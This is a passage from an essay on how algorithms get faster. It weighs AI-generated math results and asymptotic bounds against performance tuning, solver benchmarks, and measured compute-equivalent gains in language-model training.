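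| AlphaEvolve, complex numbers | 48 | 2.792 | 255 million |
| AlphaTensor, modulo 2 only | 47 | 2.777 | 229 million |

Both AI schemes have operation counts that grow more slowly than Strassen's, but neither improved the best asymptotic bound for matrix multiplication, because theorists had already reached an exponent below 2.38 by 1990. The schemes' correctness is not in doubt, because anyone can check a fixed scheme by multiplying out its formulas and comparing the 16 entries with those of the ordinary product.

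Dupont and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to refine their optimizer in August 2026, and this did give a new asymptotic bound. People had already set up the optimization problem, so AlphaEvolve mainly made a known search more efficient. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* cites another attempt at the record whose title mentions only "a MacBook and a proof assistant". If a laptop is enough for such searches, more people can attempt them, although the gains from this approach were tiny by then.

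In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented whole proofs from a different kind of system, an internal version of its Astra model, and estimated that finding all ten results had cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices. None of the results was a faster algorithm. The most relevant were lower bounds, which limit how efficient certain calculations can be, and a proof that a problem about grids of points is hard even to approximate. People prepared the manuscripts with the model, which also translated the proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Scientific American reported that experts had complained that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas by other mathematicians without properly citing them. So even when a proof is correct, the model may have contributed less to the discovery than it appears.

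### What OpenAI released in October 2026

On October 6, in its announcement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems and published 372 families of results, and that the average result took about three hours of computing on a commercial service. If each family corresponds to one problem, the success rate was about 9%.

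Most of the release concerns other branches of mathematics, but it includes some algorithmic bounds. The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs* lists among them an exponent of 9/4 for matrix multiplication. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, relays a summary of another manuscript, which claims a method for multiplying whole numbers whose running time grows more slowly than n log n. According to the summary, that method is also impractical.

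Some of these results have been checked much more thoroughly than others. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* reported that 127 of the solved problems, about a third, had computer-checkable proofs at release. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* later reported such proofs for 42% of the main results. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the mathematicians who advised the company on the release had not endorsed its contents.

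The matrix multiplication bound is among the best checked. OpenAI published a Lean proof for complex numbers, in addition to the outside confirmations already described. The original 13-page proof uses several existing tools, including Strassen's theory from the 1980s. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an important new step is that the proof keeps every block of the calculation. Earlier versions of Strassen's laser method discarded blocks until at most one was left for each shared variable. Keeping every block requires five times as many copies, which raises the leading constant but does not change the exponent. *What the Machine Invented* also notes that the proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size", so it does not identify a size above which anyone should switch to the new method.

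Checking a proof doesn't show how the model found it. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. How the model found the proofs matters as much as their correctness for estimating how many people could make such discoveries. If the model needed only a prompt and three hours, anyone with access could look for better algorithms, but if it needed much more help or many failed attempts, discovery still depends on scarce experts.

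### Later claims about growth rates

Later in October, OpenAI claimed a result that would affect many more algorithms. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Trying every choice for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in the 1990s, is roughly that every algorithm's worst-case running time grows exponentially with n, even for formulas built from clauses of three terms. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, OpenAI's model disproved the hypothesis by constructing an algorithm faster than it allows.

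If the proof is right, satisfiability has a new asymptotic bound, and improvement may be possible in some algorithm families where it had seemed ruled out. Many lower bounds, including the 2015 result on sequence alignment, depend on a stronger version of the hypothesis, which would also be false. Losing the 2015 result would remove the main reason to think no faster alignment method exists, though it would not provide one. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI asked outside experts, including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, to examine and explain the proof.

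In November OpenAI claimed a faster Fourier transform, along with a proof that the matrix multiplication exponent cannot go below 9/4. According to Kasanmascheff, the transform's running time grows almost as slowly as n√(log n), compared with n log n for Cooley and Tukey's method. Ignoring constants, that is a speedup of at most about 4.5-fold at a million samples. OpenAI also claims a matching lower bound, which would allow almost no further asymptotic improvement in the type of circuit it studied. It formalized both Fourier bounds in Lean.

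The matrix lower bound shows how much work remains for people after a computer has checked a proof. Accounts differ on whether the Lean version of the proof covers methods that use division; Kasanmascheff writes that it does. Outside researchers then noticed that the manuscript also contained a lower bound on the size of circuits that check a list for repeated items. This bound grows faster than the length of the list. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), citing New Scientist, reports that theorists had sought such a bound since the early 1970s and that OpenAI had not noticed it. Tel Aviv University's Or Zamir thought it might matter more than the matrix result.

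Ryan Williams of MIT was one of the people who spotted this, and OpenAI had also chosen him to help check the satisfiability result. If AI systems produce proofs faster than experts can understand them, progress could be limited by how fast the same small group of theorists can check results instead of how fast they can discover them. Lean reduces that problem for formalized proofs, but someone still has to recognize which results are useful and turn them into working algorithms.

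### Is the supply still limited?

The argument that AI has increased the supply of asymptotic improvements is based on how quickly the recent results arrived. In the 2010s, only about eight of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families improved. Between early October and late November 2026, OpenAI claimed faster methods for four well-studied problems: multiplying matrices, multiplying whole numbers, satisfiability and the Fourier transform. If all four hold up, they equal about five years of discoveries at the 2010s rate. Even if only the matrix result holds up, it would have ended 35 years of almost no progress. Computing time is also easier to expand than the number of leading theorists, so it is no longer safe to assume that the supply of discoverers is fixed.

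The other reading is that AI has shifted the shortage without ending it. All four claims come from one company, and when it released the October results, other researchers could not use its model. The company also did not say which of the roughly 3,600 other problems the model failed to solve. None of the four results has yet made working software faster. The matrix method is not known to be practical at any matrix size, and the Fourier result offers only a small gain, even ignoring constant factors. These results fall some way short of the steady flow of useful improvements that the asymptotic-gains argument depends on.

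The historical premise is the weaker part of the objection. Wealth and opportunity have strongly influenced who makes discoveries, several important algorithms had more than one discoverer, and at least one AI-generated asymptotic bound has held up under outside review. But more discoverers would use up the remaining improvements sooner. In the earlier worked example, if AI made discoveries ten times as frequent, researchers would reach the lower bound after eight years instead of 80.

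## What drives speedups in working software

The rare-breakthrough objection assumes that tuning is easy and soon runs out, while the asymptotic-gains argument assumes that better growth rates reach the people who run programs. Timings of real programs can test both assumptions, but histories of published algorithms can't, because they record when a method appeared, not how long anyone's program takes.

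### One method, 53,000 times faster

*There's Plenty of Room at the Top* shows how much tuning can speed up a single task, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the schoolbook method. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, rewriting four lines of Python in C made the program 47 times faster, and further tuning brought the total speedup to 62,806 times. Schardl's *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (2023) lists the steps as taught in an MIT course, where the timings differ somewhat and give a total speedup of 53,292 times.

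| Version | Running time (seconds) | Speedup over previous version | Speedup over Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 118 |
| Compiler's optimization settings on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 385 |
| Parallel loops | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 |
| Parallel divide and conquer | 1.30 | 2.3 | 16,197 |
| Vector instructions added by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 |
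| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 |

Every version performs the same 137 billion multiplications and additions. *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Chen, 2025) explains why the early ones are so slow. Python runs through an interpreter, which reads and carries out one statement at a time, whereas a compiler translates C into machine code in advance. Loop order matters because a processor fetches numbers from memory in blocks of neighbors and keeps recent blocks in a small, fast store called a cache. A loop that works along the rows uses every number in a block, while one that works down the columns may use only one. The six possible loop orders give the same answer but take from 178 to 3,057 seconds.

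The parallel version divides the work among the machine's 18 processor cores. Divide and conquer then repeatedly cuts the matrices into quarters until the pieces fit in the cache. This method still computes eight half-size products, compared with seven in Strassen's method, so its running time grows as n³. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.

The hardware limits how fast the program can run. Each of the 18 cores can perform 16 operations per cycle at 2.9 billion cycles a second, for a total of about 836 billion operations a second. At that rate the job would take 0.16 seconds. The Python program runs at less than a thousandth of one percent of this peak and the last version at about 42%, so more tuning could make the last version at most 2.4 times faster.

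At this size, asymptotic improvements offer much less than tuning. Strassen's method would save a factor of about 1.4 by the operation counts given earlier. The 9/4 exponent of October 2026 would save a factor of 512, on the generous assumption that the leading constant did not increase. Even then, the matrices would need about two million rows for the exponent to match the speedup from tuning, and storing one such matrix takes 32 terabytes.

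But much of the 53,292-fold gain reflects how slow the first program was. A program that called Intel's ready-made matrix library from the start would have taken 0.41 seconds and could have become only 2.5 times faster. The 18-fold gain from parallel loops also comes from using more of the machine at once, not from doing less work.

### Each new machine needs tuning again

In 2023 Schardl moved the divide-and-conquer program to a newer machine with 48 cores and 5.5 times the peak performance. With vector instructions from the compiler, it took 0.88 seconds, longer than on the old machine, and reached only 3.4% of the new peak. Telling the compiler to use wider vector instructions helped a little. A version with handwritten vector instructions took 0.052 seconds, 16 times faster than the compiler's best, and reached 58% of the peak.

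The new version is faster mostly because it accesses memory less. The compiler's code updates a row of the answer, so it loads and stores the same entries many times. The hand-written code keeps a small block of the answer in registers, the few storage slots inside the processor, until the block is finished. In a simplified example with 16 entries, this cuts loads and stores from 208 to 88. The hand-written code also copies parts of the two input matrices into small buffers, in the order the processor will read them.

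New hardware keeps creating room for tuning, but retuning mostly recovers the performance lost in the change of hardware, and no program can exceed 100% of a machine's peak. If experts keep a matrix routine at around half the peak on every generation of machines, the routine speeds up only as much as the hardware does, and its yearly rate of algorithmic progress from tuning is close to zero. The rare-breakthrough objection is therefore right that tuning has a limit for the most heavily used routines.

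Tuning gains can also vary with problem size, although a constant-factor improvement by definition doesn't. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Numerical Methods* (2019) shows that a simple matrix program performs fewer operations per second at some sizes than at others, apparently because larger matrices overflow one cache after another. Reordering the loops should therefore help much less on matrices that fit in the cache. Unlike the gain from an asymptotic improvement, this gain stops growing with n once the data outgrow every cache.

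### How hard is tuning?

In the matrix example, most of the gain was easy to get. Changing the language, the loop order and the compiler settings and running the loops in parallel made the program 6,921 times faster, and a competent programmer could probably do all of that within a few days. The last three steps made it another 7.7 times faster but take more skill.

The most advanced tuning needs specialists too. Lecture slides from UC Riverside describe a matrix program tuned for three levels of cache, with 12 nested loops and three settings. Programmers easily choose the wrong values for these settings because other programs share the cache. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a simple matrix program takes ten lines, while ATLAS, a library that tunes itself to each machine, has more than 130,000. Routines that one programmer, Kazushige Goto, had tuned by hand could still outperform ATLAS.

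Experts can't always predict which changes will make code faster. Schardl tried a second hand-written version that read from the fastest cache half as often, but it took 0.063 seconds instead of 0.052. It had to rearrange numbers inside the registers, and those instructions competed with the arithmetic for the same part of the processor. Schardl suggests this version might be the faster one on the next generation of chips. Hardware also affected the comparison with Intel's library, which was slower than the hand-written code on 48 cores but faster on 24.

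Specialist tuning also depends on scarce people, although the objection treats tuning as work for ordinary programmers and only asymptotic improvement as work for rare talents. Theorists also spend years on constant factors, as one of Hanson's readers said of sorting. In *Software Performance Engineering*, a research seminar report, Ding, Leiserson and colleagues call the study of fast software a "fragmented discipline" and want to make it a rigorous science. If they succeed, specialist tuning may need fewer exceptional people.

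### Ordinary programs have more left to gain

Few programs get as much attention as matrix multiplication. Demmel (2012) wrote in *Single Processor Machines* that most applications run at less than 10% of the hardware's peak speed, and that the memory system causes most of the loss within a single processor. After half a century of programming, most applications therefore still had room to run at least ten times faster without any change in how their running time grows with input size.

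John Wentworth's *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes how little effort such gains can take. As a student, Wentworth was simulating chemical reactions inside a cell, one reaction at a time, and a professor recommended booking a supercomputer. Wentworth spent three days rewriting the Python program in C and optimizing it, which made it about a hundred times faster, and ran it on a laptop in an hour. At a company, a similar rewrite cut the time needed to produce a recommendation from about a second to less than a hundredth of a second. In a quick test on 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, a standard numerical library took 40 milliseconds and a simple Python program took more than two minutes, over 3,000 times as long.

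The same collection also suggests that known asymptotic improvements don't always reach users. Scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, once included a program that guessed translations by counting how often each French word and each English word appeared in matching sentences. For every possible pair of words, it searched all the sentences. With 30,000 words in each language and 100,000 sentences, that is about 90 trillion checks. Going through the sentences and counting only the pairs that occur takes about 10 million. The fix was to swap the order of the loops and store only the nonzero counts, which required no new theory. Wentworth found speedups of more than a thousandfold in at least two other parts of the library.

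These stories come from one programmer and were chosen to show that large gains exist, so they are weak evidence of how common such gains are. They do show that an obvious improvement in growth rate can fail to reach the users of a popular library. Mytton more broadly questions how many published algorithms appear in the applications most programmers write.

Programmers also keep creating new room for speedups. Chen calls performance the currency of computing, because programmers trade it for other things they want, such as clearer code, security or less work. In the early decades, many programs needed intense tuning to fit on small machines. Tuning fell out of favor as processors' clock speeds rose every year until about 2004, which let programmers write slower code. It became worthwhile again when clock speeds stopped rising. This history does not follow the order that the objection implies,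 with tuning first and growth rates later.

### Solvers for hard problems

The evidence so far comes from single programs, but Grace measured progress across whole fields up to 2013, including some in which programs solve problems that take exponential time in the worst case.

One such problem is satisfiability, or SAT. SAT solvers compete every year or two on published sets of logical formulas, and Grace compared the 2007, 2009 and 2011 contests. For 189 formulas from industry or designed by hand that appeared in two consecutive contests, the best solver needed 35% less time on average after two years, a speedup of about 24% a year. Results varied widely between formulas. Some became almost trivial to solve, about 6% had solving times that changed by less than 1%, and a few took two to ten times longer.

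Grace then sorted the formulas by how long they took in the earlier contest. She also compared random formulas, which were new in each contest but came from the same roughly 25 types. For each type, she took the 25th and 75th percentiles of solving time. The yearly speedups below are based on the average ratio of the later solving time to the solving time two years earlier.

| Time in the earlier contest | Industrial and handcrafted | Random, faster quarter mark | Random, slower quarter mark |
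|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 10% (20 formulas) | −20% (10 cases) | none |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 16% (59) | 49% (10) | 89% (4) |
| Over 100 seconds | 31% (110) | 189% (7) | 32% (14) |

In the first two columns, speedups were larger on harder formulas, and the easiest random formulas took longer to solve than before. The pattern reverses in the last column, but one of its two groups has only four cases. The first column is the best evidence because it compares the same formulas and includes the most.

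Luck could produce part of this pattern. A formula that took unusually long in one contest because no solver happened to suit it will probably take less time in the next, and one that a solver finished quickly through a lucky guess will probably take longer. But Grace's averages leave out formulas that no solver could finish in one of the contests, so they miss the gains from solving a formula for the first time, which can be the largest. In one set of historical comparisons that Grace reproduces, a 1994 solver needed 311 seconds for a formula that a 1996 solver finished in 0.02 seconds. Every solver from 1994 to 2008 failed to finish another formula in the same set. João Marques-Silva, who collected these records, chose the formulas to show fast progress.

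Difficulty is also different from size, since a formula with a million variables can be easy while one with a few hundred can be too hard to solve. But it matters to users in much the same way, because faster machines and better solvers let them attempt harder formulas. Grace points out that if solvers really do improve more on harder problems, progress on a particular problem should slow as solvers make it easier. Continued fast progress then depends on people moving to harder problems, just as the asymptotic-gains argument depends on people moving to larger ones.

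Mixed integer programming improved much faster. It finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send on each route. The mathematician Robert Bixby, who co-founded the company behind the solver CPLEX, reported tests of versions of CPLEX from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 real problems, apparently all on the same hardware. The software roughly doubled in speed every year, making it tens of thousands of times faster over 16 years, though some versions brought more than five times as much progress as others. Gurobi, a rival solver launched in 2009, sped up across a range of problem sizes in its first year, but by less in the second half than in the first.

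Grace warns that mixed integer programming is a poor guide to software in general because it drew attention for having improved so much. In linear programming, a simpler relative in which quantities can be fractions, Bixby's figures show a clear slowdown. Software for one class of linear programs became 3,300 times faster before 2004 but improved little more by 2011. The figures don't link this slowdown to a growing reliance on asymptotic improvements.

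Chess and factoring are harder to interpret. The best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and perhaps half of that came from hardware. On equal hardware, a 2006 version of the program Rybka was about 200 points weaker than a later one, but nearly all the progress between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, reaching 222 digits. The computing time used to set these records also rose about ten-thousand-fold after 1990, so the records alone don't show how much the algorithms contributed.

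Later experiments separated software from hardware more cleanly. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (Fichte et al., 2020) compared old and new solvers on old and new machines. As Gwern summarizes it, performance had risen about 2.5-fold since 2000, with software contributing slightly more than hardware, and new solvers on old machines beat old solvers on new ones. The total is far below the roughly 74-fold gain that Grace's rate of 24% a year would give over 20 years, probably because the two figures measure different things. If harder formulas take exponentially longer, even a large speedup adds only modestly to the number of formulas a solver can finish within a time limit. Gwern also cites a chess experiment by the blogger hippke, who estimated that with today's software a desktop computer could have beaten the world champion in 1994. IBM's purpose-built Deep Blue did so in 1997.

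### Gains that fit neither category

A SAT solver tries values for the variables in a logical formula and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers also identify which choices caused the contradiction and record a rule that keeps them from trying that combination again. This heuristic usually helps, but on some formulas it saves almost no time, and the solver's worst-case running time is still exponential.

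Sherry and Thompson's record would therefore show no improvement. Yet the speedup can grow with the size of the problem, so it isn't a constant-factor gain either. Suppose that on formulas from circuit design, an old solver takes about 2^(n/10) steps for n variables and a new one takes 2^(n/20). The new solver is about a thousand times faster at 200 variables and a million times faster at 400. Both solvers might still take 2ⁿ steps on formulas built to defeat them.

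Chess works the same way, although the board never gets larger. Grace cites an estimate that each extra level of search takes six times as much work. If a program skipped enough bad moves to lower that factor to five, it would do about a sixth of the work when searching ten levels ahead and about a thirty-eighth when searching twenty. Faster hardware allows deeper searches, so the same improvement saves a larger share of the work over time.

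Heuristics weaken the rare-breakthrough objection's claim that only new theory can bring large gains once tuning runs out. Programmers find heuristics by experiment, often in small steps, and can test them without proving anything. In an interview that Grace quotes, Robert Houdart, who wrote the leading chess program of 2013 on his own, credits ideas from open-source programs and online discussions. Twenty years earlier, he says, a programmer had to invent every part of a chess engine from scratch. Sharing ideas makes it easier for new people to contribute, although Grace found no corresponding recent acceleration in chess ratings.

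These gains are less dependable than those proved by a theorem. A user whose problems differ from the test set may see no speedup or even a slowdown, as would have happened between contests with the easiest random formulas. Solver designers can also tailor their programs to formulas they expect to see again. Grace doubts that this had much effect in SAT, because performance improved more on the random formulas, which change every time, than on the repeated ones.

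### Algorithms too costly to run

A galactic algorithm has an excellent growth rate but would be fastest only on inputs larger than anyone will ever have. Fast matrix multiplication is the standard example. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* includes the joke that the theoretical methods might be the fastest if matrices had as many entries as the universe has atoms.

The size of a method's leading constant determines whether it is galactic, meaning faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Suppose a matrix multiplication method with exponent 2.25 has a leading constant a million times that of the schoolbook method, which has exponent 3. It needs fewer operations only when n^0.75 exceeds a million, so the matrices must have more than 100 million rows. Storing one matrix of that size takes 80 petabytes. If the constant is a billion times the schoolbook method's, the matrices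 must have more than a trillion rows.

Operation counts can also overstate the advantage of a method that moves more data. MIT OpenCourseWare rates efficient use of memory as about ten times more important than the number of arithmetic operations. For matrices with 4,096 rows, Strassen's method reduces the number of operations by a factor of 1.4. To beat a schoolbook program running at 58% of the machine's peak speed, it must run at more than about 41% of peak, despite its extra additions and less regular use of memory. Carefully written versions of Strassen's and similar methods have beaten Intel's library on matrices of moderate size.

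Strassen's method is therefore an exception to Wentworth's claim that asymptotic improvements in practice are either useless or worth a factor of a thousand or more. The claim fits the other cases better, since adding a database index or fixing the translation program brings an enormous gain and the recent shortest-path methods bring none. If most asymptotic improvements fit the claim, few users get a speedup near the average across many algorithm families, because most get nothing and some get a great deal.

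Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, defends work on impractical algorithms on the blog Windows on Theory. He gives the usual argument that once someone finds any polynomial-time algorithm for a problem, others tend to find one with a small exponent and a reasonable constant. His example is linear programming, which the ellipsoid method solved in polynomial time but too slowly to be useful. Interior-point methods later made polynomial-time solutions practical.

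Barak asks whether this pattern has a reason or is a series of accidents. He imagines a book of the best possible algorithms for every problem, modeled on the mathematician Paul Erdős's imaginary book of perfect proofs. For some problems, the best algorithm is brute force, which means trying every possibility. An algorithm that beats brute force proves that its problem is not one of these, even if the algorithm is too impractical to run. Barak expects the best algorithm for a problem where brute force can be beaten to be much faster than brute force, and he expects researchers to get closer to it once they know it exists. He adds that targets such as a lower growth rate force theorists to find new ideas, which may be useful on other problems.

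If Barak is right, a count of useful algorithms understates what theorists have achieved, because some impractical results are the first step toward practical ones. Barak's argument also implies that an asymptotic improvement may need years of further work, much of it on constants, before any user benefits. But the argument applies to problems for which brute force was the only known method. The schoolbook method for matrix multiplication was already polynomial, and more than fifty years after Strassen, the methods with the lowest exponents still have no practical use. By Liu's count, very few textbook problems might still allow an exponential improvement, so few future impractical algorithms for these problems will hold the same kind of promise as the ellipsoid method did.

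## Improvements in language-model training that grow with compute

Asymptotic improvements become more valuable as problems grow, and few computations have grown as fast as language-model training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training runs have grown 4.2-fold a year, doubling about every six months. If growing problems can keep algorithmic progress fast in any field, they should do so in language-model training.

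A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training uses a large collection of text to adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The usual measure of error is the loss, which falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Researchers measure training computation by the number of arithmetic operations, which is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

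### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a training method can vary with the amount of computation. If an old method needs C operations to reach a certain loss and a new method needs C ÷ f(C), then f(C) is the new method's gain at that scale.

An improvement is scale-invariant, and resembles a constant-factor improvement, if f(C) is the same for every C. It is scale-dependent if f(C) changes with C. Gundlach and colleagues stress the difference between the whole function and its value at one point, because you can't tell from a single measurement which kind of improvement it is.

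The gain can also be infinite, if the old method stops improving before it reaches the chosen level of performance. The size of a finite gain also depends on that level. In image recognition, for example, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found the fastest progress at 88% accuracy, the highest it considered. Gains that grow with scale could produce this pattern, but so could the small number of models that reach 88%.

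### Exponents in place of growth rates

Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of several sizes and fitted the results to the formula

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α).

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute increases. They compared LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward, with Transformers, which compare the tokens in a passage directly.

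| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with older components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Transformer with modern components | 86.2 | 0.093 |

Setting two of these losses equal shows that a modern Transformer needs about 4,200 × C^0.72 operations to match an LSTM trained with C operations. Like method B in the sorting example, the Transformer has a larger leading constant but a lower growth rate, with training computation in place of problem size. The crossover is at about 10¹³ operations, although the fit is unreliable for runs that small. Above it, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training computation multiplies its gain over the LSTM by about 2.4. The curves give a gain of roughly 6 at 10¹⁵ operations, 40 at 10¹⁷ and 3,000 at 10²².

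The analogy does not extend to proof. Merge sort provably takes on the order of n log n steps for every n, whereas the exponent 0.093 describes only the runs that Gundlach and colleagues tried, and the trend could change outside that range. Nobody has proved a lower bound either, so how much better an exponent could be is unknown.

Unlike the growth rate of a sorting algorithm, a fitted exponent also depends on the text and on how well researchers have tuned the training settings. Researchers have spent years tuning transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale up LSTMs. They accept that a thorough search for LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

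### Many small improvements

Before comparing growth rates, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
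| Adjusting parameters with AdamW instead of simple gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Marking token positions by rotation instead of adding fixed waves | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, the formula applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula | 1.09 |
| A newer schedule for the size of each adjustment | under 1.05 |

These gains look like the results of tuning. Gains from such components were also generally smaller in later comparisons than in the papers that introduced them.

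Successive speedups multiply when each is measured against the version before it, but gains measured by removing one component at a time don't necessarily multiply. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from LSTM to the older Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold combined gain, but the measured gain is 7.9-fold. For four of the changes made to the Transformer itself, the predicted gain is 3.55-fold and the measured gain is 1.33-fold. Parts that developers chose to work together work less well when one of them is replaced. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

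The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues found that the four changes gave a gain of 1.33 when measured from fitted curves and 2.7 when measured from individual training runs. Both gains are much smaller than the estimates of total progress in language models, which are in the thousands.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

The scaling runs suggest that a much larger gain could come from switching from LSTMs to Transformers. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, the LSTMs had up to about 20 million, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and about 25 times as much to reach 4.4, according to the fitted curves. By contrast, the older and modern Transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the gains from components added since 2017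 seem to depend little on scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the size of the largest training runs in 2023 and calculated a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain, or about 1,270-fold, came from two scale-dependent changes: replacing LSTMs with Transformers, and dividing computation better between model size and the amount of text. The other changes they included together gave a gain of about 2.6-fold.

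The first version of the paper gave different figures, including a total of 6,930-fold and a combined gain of 6.28 in the ablations instead of 7.9. It reached the same conclusion, crediting 89% of the total to the same two changes. But the total halved between versions, so it is clearly sensitive to the details of the experiments.

For a sensitivity test in the current version, Gundlach and colleagues held the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations fixed and varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, but the two algorithmic changes accounted for most of it throughout. The study is therefore better evidence that a few changes dominated than of how large the total gain was.

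In the Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects to how far the results are extrapolated. In the first version, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusions reached 10²³. He points out that scale dependence might itself depend on scale. For example, an advantage that grows between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations could stop growing at 10¹⁹.

Other experiments give mixed support. In work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, in models of speech. Hestness and others found no difference in steepness between LSTMs and another kind of recurrent network, and Bansal and others found little difference between several designs, including an LSTM-Transformer hybrid. The last two studies measured how loss falls with more data rather than more computation, so they do not directly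 contradict the result, but they are a reason to doubt that better designs usually bring better exponents.

### Dividing computation between model and data

The other large change was in how developers divide computation between model size and training text, and it required no new network. A fixed amount of computation can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Kaplan and others advised spending most of any increase on a larger model. With ten times the computation, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and others found that both should grow by about the same factor, or roughly 3.2 for a tenfold increase. Their recipe is known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained with it.

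Assuming Hoffmann's formula for the loss is correct, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that switching from the older advice yields almost no gain at 10¹⁹ operations, a gain of about 3.4-fold at 10²² and about 7-fold at 10²³. Below 10¹⁹ the older advice becomes worse again, so the switch does not simply change the exponent. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) had earlier estimated a two- to fourfold gain for the largest models of the time.

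Later researchers traced the older advice to measurement errors. The 2020 experiments used small models, left some parameters out of the count, and used the same warm-up period, during which the learning rate gradually rises, for runs of every length. The mistake made very little difference for training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, which helps explain why researchers had little reason to notice it earlier.

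### Progress depends on the reference

Scale-dependent gains make it hard to say how fast methods are improving, even if every measurement is accurate. In the earlier mixture-of-experts example, the gain grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token.

The first figure is the right one for estimating how much the Transformer contributed to today's models, and the second for judging whether this year's method is better than last year's.

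### The record of published models

Ho and colleagues estimated progress by fitting one formula to results they collected for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, rather than by training series of networks for comparison. The formula assumes that better methods have the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters or tokens, and that the multiplier grows at a constant rate each year. They concluded that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months.

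The formula treats all progress as scale-invariant, so Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents differed between designs or changed over time. They tested about 90 versions by fitting each one without some of the language models and checking how well it predicted those models. The version with constant exponents predicted best, with a fit of about 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the versions with changing exponents scored between 0.88 and 0.91. If the switch to Transformers had greatly changed the exponent, one might expect the versions that allowed for the change to predict better.

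This is only weak evidence against Gundlach and colleagues, because the versions fitted almost equally well. Models also became larger over the same years as their methods became newer, so a formula in which progress depends on the date can fit the record well even if much of the gain comes from size. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this happened. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not resolve the question with more recent models, because its starting models covered too narrow a range of training compute.

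Whitfill (2025) raises a different problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Companies choose how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are. If companies with better methods also use more data, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to data and understates progress, but if better methods let them use less data, it overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the correlation.

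Experiments that hold the method fixed suggest that the bias overstates progress. They put the exponent for data at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The formula divides by this exponent to find the rate of progress, so Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the rate is about nine times too high. Dividing the logarithm of a threefold yearly gain by nine would leave a gain of only about 13% a year. Whitfill warns that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Gundlach and colleagues' controlled experiments are small, but their main advantage is that they avoid this bias.

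### Which other improvements depend on scale?

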